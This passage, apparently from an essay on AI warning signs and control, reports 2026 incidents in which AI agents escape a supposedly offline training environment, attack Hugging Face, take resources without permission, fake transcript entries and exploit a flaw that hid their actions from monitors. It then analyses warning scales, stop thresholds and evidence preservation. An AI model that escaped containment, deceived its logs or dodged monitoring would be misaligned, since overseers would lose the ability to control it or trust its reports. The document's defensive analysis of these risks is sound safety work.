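A second pause followed in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents' behaviour towards government websites, while Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* linked it to an agent that got out of a supposedly offline training environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

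OpenAI used the time to have its own AI agents attack its training environments. Since July it had kept a few outside connections to services such as logging and authentication. The agents got some internet access through weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

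The new restrictions lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still advocated training frontier models with no live internet access. The company said that it monitored every internal use of these models that involved tools, and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development. It also cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to meet its safety standards.

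Most of these measures contain a model without changing its goals. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. The isolation uses sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, which are ordinary security tools rather than enforcement hardware.

METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

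A weakness of that kind makes silence much weaker evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose it cuts the detection rate in the earlier example from 80 to 20 per cent. Even if only 10 per cent of misaligned models are patient, a silent month then leaves an 18 per cent chance of misalignment instead of 7 per cent. Engineers who didn't know about the weakness would still put the chance at 7 per cent. OpenAI's review of past activity shows how much can stay hidden. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

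Anthropic also slowed down, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that an incident was the reason. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors.

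If Amodei is right about the reason for the delay, it is evidence that developers sometimes act on forecasts without waiting for an alarm. But the delay came after months of incidents across the industry, and he had already called for slower development in September, so the incidents may have influenced it. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

By early December the most far-reaching measures were still proposals. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal law because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind every company. The law would require companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and it would let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should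 exceed human intelligence. The Chip Security Act was also still before Congress.

The prediction that escape attempts wouldn't be news was therefore wrong. Business Standard reports that the incidents, along with warnings from inside the industry, "vaulted the safety debate into the mainstream". Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to right about how deep the response would go. OpenAI decided how long its own pauses would last, and it can restore internet access when it judges its safeguards good enough. Nobody died in the July attack, so titotal's prediction about deliberate killings remains untested.

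### What a prepared response needs

A warning is useful only if it comes while people can still prevent the worst outcome. People also have to recognise that AI caused the incident and be surprised enough to change their minds. A slow series of incidents, each slightly worse than the last, may never surprise them that much. Even a clear warning can lead people to want more AI instead of more restraint. Hugging Face detected the July attack largely with its own AI, so a company could reasonably conclude that it needs to buy better defensive AI.

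*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to give early warning of missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts first choose indicators, which are behaviours to watch for. An indication is documented evidence that one of these behaviours is happening, and it can trigger a response planned in advance.

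The report has seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Evidence about them determines a warning level.

- Level 0 means that nobody has observed any indications.
- Level 1 means that indications have appeared only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
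- Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern.
- Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment or measurable harm.
- Level 5 means that control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

The July attack shows how hard such a scale can be to apply. The agents were taking part in a test, which suggests level 1. But they also acquired resources without permission, faked entries in their transcripts and harmed a real company, which suggests level 4. People might delay a planned response while they argued about which level applied. A patient adversary poses a more basic problem because it could keep the scale at level 0. Treating that level as evidence of safety would be the mistake shown in the Bayesian example.

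Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level applies today. They also recognise that control could fail in ways nobody has thought of, that dangerous systems may be in wide use by level 4, and that AI systems can act faster than people can respond.

#### Thresholds set in advance

A threshold should depend on the cost of each possible mistake. Let an unnecessary stop cost 1, and let failing to stop a misaligned model cost H. If stopping a misaligned model prevents the whole loss, and p is the chance that the model is misaligned, stopping is better on average when

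p × H > 1 − p, or H > (1 − p)/p.

In the earlier example, the engineers start with p at 20 per cent, so without monitoring they should stop the model if H is above 4. If 90 per cent of misaligned models are patient, the engineers should stop the model after an alarm if H is above 2.5, and after a silent month if H is above 4.1. Monitoring therefore affects the decision only if H is between 2.5 and 4.1. If 10 per cent are patient, the range widens to about 0.3 to 13.6.

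Now suppose a misaligned model could do 1,000 times as much damage as an unnecessary stop. The engineers should then stop the model whether or not an alarm sounds. Running it would be justified only if the chance of misalignment were below about 0.1 per cent, and no amount of silence in the example lowers it that far. The calculation supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to act before a clear warning comes, if one accepts a starting probability as high as 20 per cent.

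Even with stakes that high, an alarm can change what someone who starts at 0.05 per cent should do. It raises the probability to about 0.7 per cent if patience is rare, in which case they should stop the model, but only to 0.08 per cent if patience is common, in which case they should carry on. People who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about how to respond to the same alarm if they disagree about how common patience is. It would be better to settle this before the alarm goes off.

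Developers already set some thresholds in advance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Alarms from enforcement hardware would require thresholds based on what a model has tried to do rather than what it can do. For example, engineers might only log a first faulty proof, suspend an agent that reuses an expired licence, and suspend every copy of a model that offers someone a bribe.

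#### Attribution and evidence

Enforcement hardware could make it easier to trace an attack. Hugging Face at first didn't know whose agents had attacked it. A device that required each request to identify the model and account behind it could show who was responsible at once, unless the agent was using stolen credentials. The device would have to record accepted requests as well as refused ones.

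Finding out why something happened takes more evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. Its engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA later sent seven spacecraft to land on the Moon, and six succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong.

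This is too harsh as a description of 2026. METR's investigators and OpenAI linked the July attack to unsolvable tasks and to training that had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round controls. That explanation is useful, but it doesn't identify which part of the model produces the behaviour or show that retraining would remove it.

To investigate further, researchers need the model as it was when the alarm went off. Before retraining it, developers should save its weights, its reasoning, its messages to other agents and the device's log, and keep these records where the agents can't alter them. If developers retrain first, they can't repeat the incident under different conditions, and they may teach the model to hide its intentions.

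OpenAI now treats the investigation of misalignment incidents as part of the argument for continuing to train a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in other dangerous industries. The approach suits the problem of silence because a developer has to give positive reasons to think a model is safe and can't rely on a lack of alarms. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

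#### Authority to stop

An alarm achieves little if the people who receive it can't stop the system or don't want to. After the June alert at OpenAI, on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A written rule to stop after any unauthorised gain of administrator rights would have removed that choice, but only once staff had recognised the takeover.

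OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a risk tier for loss of control and procedures for investigating and reporting serious incidents. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, who also bear the commercial cost of stopping, can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. Amodei's proposed law would give a regulator some of the leaders' power, but only over releases, and the July attack came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

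Enforcement hardware could give someone outside the company the power to stop a model. With Petrie's embedded off-switch, chips stop when their licences run out, so the authoriser could halt a model by declining to issue new ones, without having to persuade the company to act. The licences would have to be short, because a monthly licence would run out far too late to stop agents as fast as those in July.

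An automatic stop would be faster still, but false alarms would trigger it too. In the example where patience is common, stopping every model that caused an alarm would halt 40 aligned models a month to catch 16 misaligned ones. A short automatic suspension would be easier to accept. Somebody outside the company would then decide from the saved evidence whether the model may run again.
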